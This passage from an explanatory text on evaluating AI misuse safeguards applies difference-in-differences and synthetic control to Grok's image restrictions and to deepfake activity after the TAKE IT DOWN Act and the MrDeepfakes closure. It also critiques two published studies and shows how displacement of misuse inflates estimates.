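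The count must also include images from the edit button, or free users who moved there will seem to have stopped making images. The estimate then depends on parallel trends between free users and subscribers within each country. The days from 29 December to 8 January provide a check, because the ratio between the tiers' counts should have stayed roughly constant during the surge if the trends were parallel. The ratio would have changed if the fad reached free users later than subscribers.

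To estimate the effect of the legal block, X would compare accounts of the same tier in countries with and without it. The analysis has to use Grok in X and exclude the public account, where a worldwide block began the same day. Malaysia and Indonesia need separate treatment because both had already blocked Grok altogether, according to PBS.

| Comparison | What it would estimate | Assumption it would break |
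|---|---|---|
| Free users and subscribers, 9–14 January | Subscriber limit | No interference, because free users can subscribe |
| Countries with and without the legal block | Legal block | Parallel trends, if the outcry was stronger where the images were illegal |
| Malaysia and Indonesia with their neighbours | Ban on all of Grok | Parallel trends, because governments probably acted where concern was greatest |
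| Grok's public account and its separate app | Limits on the public account | No interference, because the app is an obvious alternative |
| All users before and after 14 January | Worldwide block | No other changes, because the surge was probably fading |

The subscriber comparison is the best of these, because X can correct much of its main fault by holding the tiers fixed and counting every route to an image. Its standard errors need to allow for heavy users, since nine people accounted for 20.3% of the confirmed cases in Fontana and colleagues' sample.

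### Synthetic control

Sometimes only one unit changes, and no single comparison unit resembles it. Synthetic control combines several untreated units, called donors, into a weighted mixture that follows the treated unit closely before the change. If Y₁ₜ is the treated unit's outcome in week t and Yⱼₜ is donor j's, the estimated effect is

Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

The weights wⱼ cannot be negative, and they sum to 1. In this example, a weight of two thirds on donor P and one third on donor Q reproduces a forum's first three weeks exactly:

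| Weekly posts | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated forum | 60 | 70 | 80 | 110 |
| Donor P | 40 | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| Donor Q | 100 | 110 | 100 | 120 |
| Mixture | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The estimated effect in week 4 is 110 − 90 = 20 extra posts. This estimate is correct only if the mixture would have kept matching the forum without the change, and if the change did not affect the donors.

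### Three websites after a law and a closure

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used this method to study two events a week apart. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made its enactment almost certain. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. Neither event was a safeguard inside an AI model. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the two events as one intervention and cannot separate their effects.

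The researchers followed three other websites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, 23 of them after the vote. They named 4chan, an anonymous forum, but withheld the names of Websites A and B to avoid sending them visitors. On each site, they compared the sections most likely to contain sexual deepfakes with a mixture of its other pornographic sections. They counted weekly posts and, on the two unnamed sites, newly active contributors, those who had not posted in the previous two months.

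To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they ran a permutation test across the sections of each site. For each section, they calculated the average squared gap between the section and its synthetic control, then divided the average after the vote by the average before it. Website A's deepfake posts had a ratio of 79.1, the largest of 27 sections, so the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Section and outcome | Average weekly gap | Rank of ratio | p-value |
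|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts on the adult requests board | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfake contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
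| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity to other platforms instead of suppressing it. The figures show no sign of a general decline on these sites, but they are weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused the increases.

Posts on Website A diverged from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote, and the gap was plain by mid-April. Users may have anticipated the American law, but the UK's Online Safety Act also had a compliance deadline on 16 March. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date back to that deadline, the average gap in posts changed little, from 737.1 to 762.7, but the ratio rose from 79.1 to 634.9. The ratio probably rose because the synthetic control no longer had to match the weeks in which the two were already diverging. The researchers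 acknowledge that this check cannot distinguish anticipation of the American law from an effect of the British one.

The 4chan result has a different problem because an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and posting was still recovering when the House voted. The paper calls the increase significant, but its p-value of 0.10 is the lowest possible with ten boards. The researchers labelled a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the requests board and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes. This supports the choice of board, but doesn't show that such requests became more common after the vote.

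On Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed steeply for a month. The site had introduced the tag only recently, so some of the growth may come from users adopting it. The researchers also warn that users may have avoided the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags. AI image tools may have been growing faster than other kinds of pornography for reasons unrelated to the law, and the donors could not reproduce such a new acceleration.

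The increase is also too large for simple migration to fully explain. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 recorded posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week on average, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Activity on MrDeepfakes may have been well above its average near the end, but its former users would have had to post far more than before to account for the whole rise.

### How displacement inflates an estimate

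Researchers rarely have direct evidence of displacement, which would show incidents falling in one place and the same users causing them in another. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found that 4chan users mentioned tools for making sexual deepfakes more often in July and August 2025, after Civitai, a site that hosts image models, removed models of real people in May. The researchers suggest possible displacement, but their data begin on 9 June, so they cannot compare the mentions with the level before the removal.

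Displacement matters most when misuse moves to the comparison group. Suppose two products each have 1,000 incidents a month. A filter halves the number on the first product, but 250 of the 500 incidents it prevents there move to the second, which has no filter.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with the filter | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| Comparison product | 1,000 | 1,250 | +250 |
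| Total | 2,000 | 1,750 | −250 |

Difference-in-differences gives −500 − 250 = −750 incidents, three times the true reduction of 250. In general, if the filter stops P incidents on its own product and a share m of them moves to a single comparison product, the estimated reduction is P(1 + m) and the true reduction is P(1 − m).

Using more comparison products reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. If the 250 incidents spread evenly over ten comparison products, each gains 25 and the estimate is −525, which is close to the filter's effect on its own product but still more than twice the overall benefit. If the incidents move to a competitor's service that nobody measures, the estimate is −500, and the company has no sign that any of them moved.

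One remedy is to add up incidents across every product that a blocked user could turn to. For Grok, the total would include the public account, the edit button, the separate app and the website. In the example, adding the two products' incidents gives the correct reduction of 250. But a total is noisier than a single count, which matters most when incidents are rare. If each product had 10 incidents a month instead of 1,000, the total would fall from 20 to 17.5 with a standard error of about 6, so one month of data would be far too little to detect the reduction. The total also covers only the company's own products, so victims' complaints and other outside records are needed to catch misuse that moves elsewhere.

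The total still needs a comparison group, ideally one that attackers cannot easily use. A product sold only to schools under contract might qualify, since a blocked user can't just open an account. If its incidents had stayed at 1,000 in the example, comparing the other two products with it would show that incidents fell by 500 on the filtered product, which is the direct effect, and rose by 250 on the open one, which is displacement. But a product different enough not to attract attackers may also follow a different trend. A company with many products can instead group those that share users and switch on the filter for a whole group at a time. Most displacement then stays inside the treated group, although the study has fewer units.

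Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's donors have a related weakness. They are sections of the same websites, so a contributor who starts posting deepfakes may post less elsewhere on the site. That would lower the synthetic control and exaggerate the estimated increase.

### Before-and-after estimates for deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues studied whether 22 laws, company policies and international agreements affected the number of deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database. They predicted each month's count from the time trend, Google searches for "deepfake" and the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools. They then calculated the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted counts, and tested whether its average changed between the three months before each law, policy or agreement and the three months after. They had no comparison group. The table gives the six results they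 highlight, in standard deviations, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Event | Date | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California deepfake laws | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
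| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues say the method shows associations in time, yet they write that TikTok's early intervention "did work". They argue that a platform can control what its users post, while international agreements can't reach anonymous users of open-source tools. This explanation is plausible, but these data can't support it.

The database averaged 0.2 deepfake incidents a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month from then until February 2022. A three-month window would therefore contain less than one incident on average, and at the higher rate it would contain none 41% of the time by chance. TikTok's apparent success may reflect the absence of one or two news stories, which need not have involved TikTok because the database covers deepfakes everywhere.

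The small p-value is weak evidence of an effect. The method takes logarithms, so months without incidents need a substitute value. If that value is the same for every such month, their results differ only through the prediction, which changes slowly. Three months without incidents then give almost identical results, and a t-test on six monthly values can make a chance gap look like a precise effect.

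The timing also doesn't support the idea that TikTok's policy caused the fall. When Abraham and colleagues searched the series for lasting shifts, they dated the start of the low period to July 2020, a month before the policy, though that date is imprecise because there were so few incidents.

Other events are too close together to separate. An American executive order, a G7 code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration all came between 30 October and 1 November 2023, so their windows contain nearly the same months. The study dates the EU AI Act from its entry into force, although its first prohibitions applied only in February 2025. When the researchers grouped events into four waves and used six-month windows, the first two waves coincided with significant increases of 1.00 and 1.12 standard deviations. They attribute those increases to a trend that was already rising. The study has no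 comparison group, so the fall after TikTok's policy could equally have had causes unrelated to the policy.
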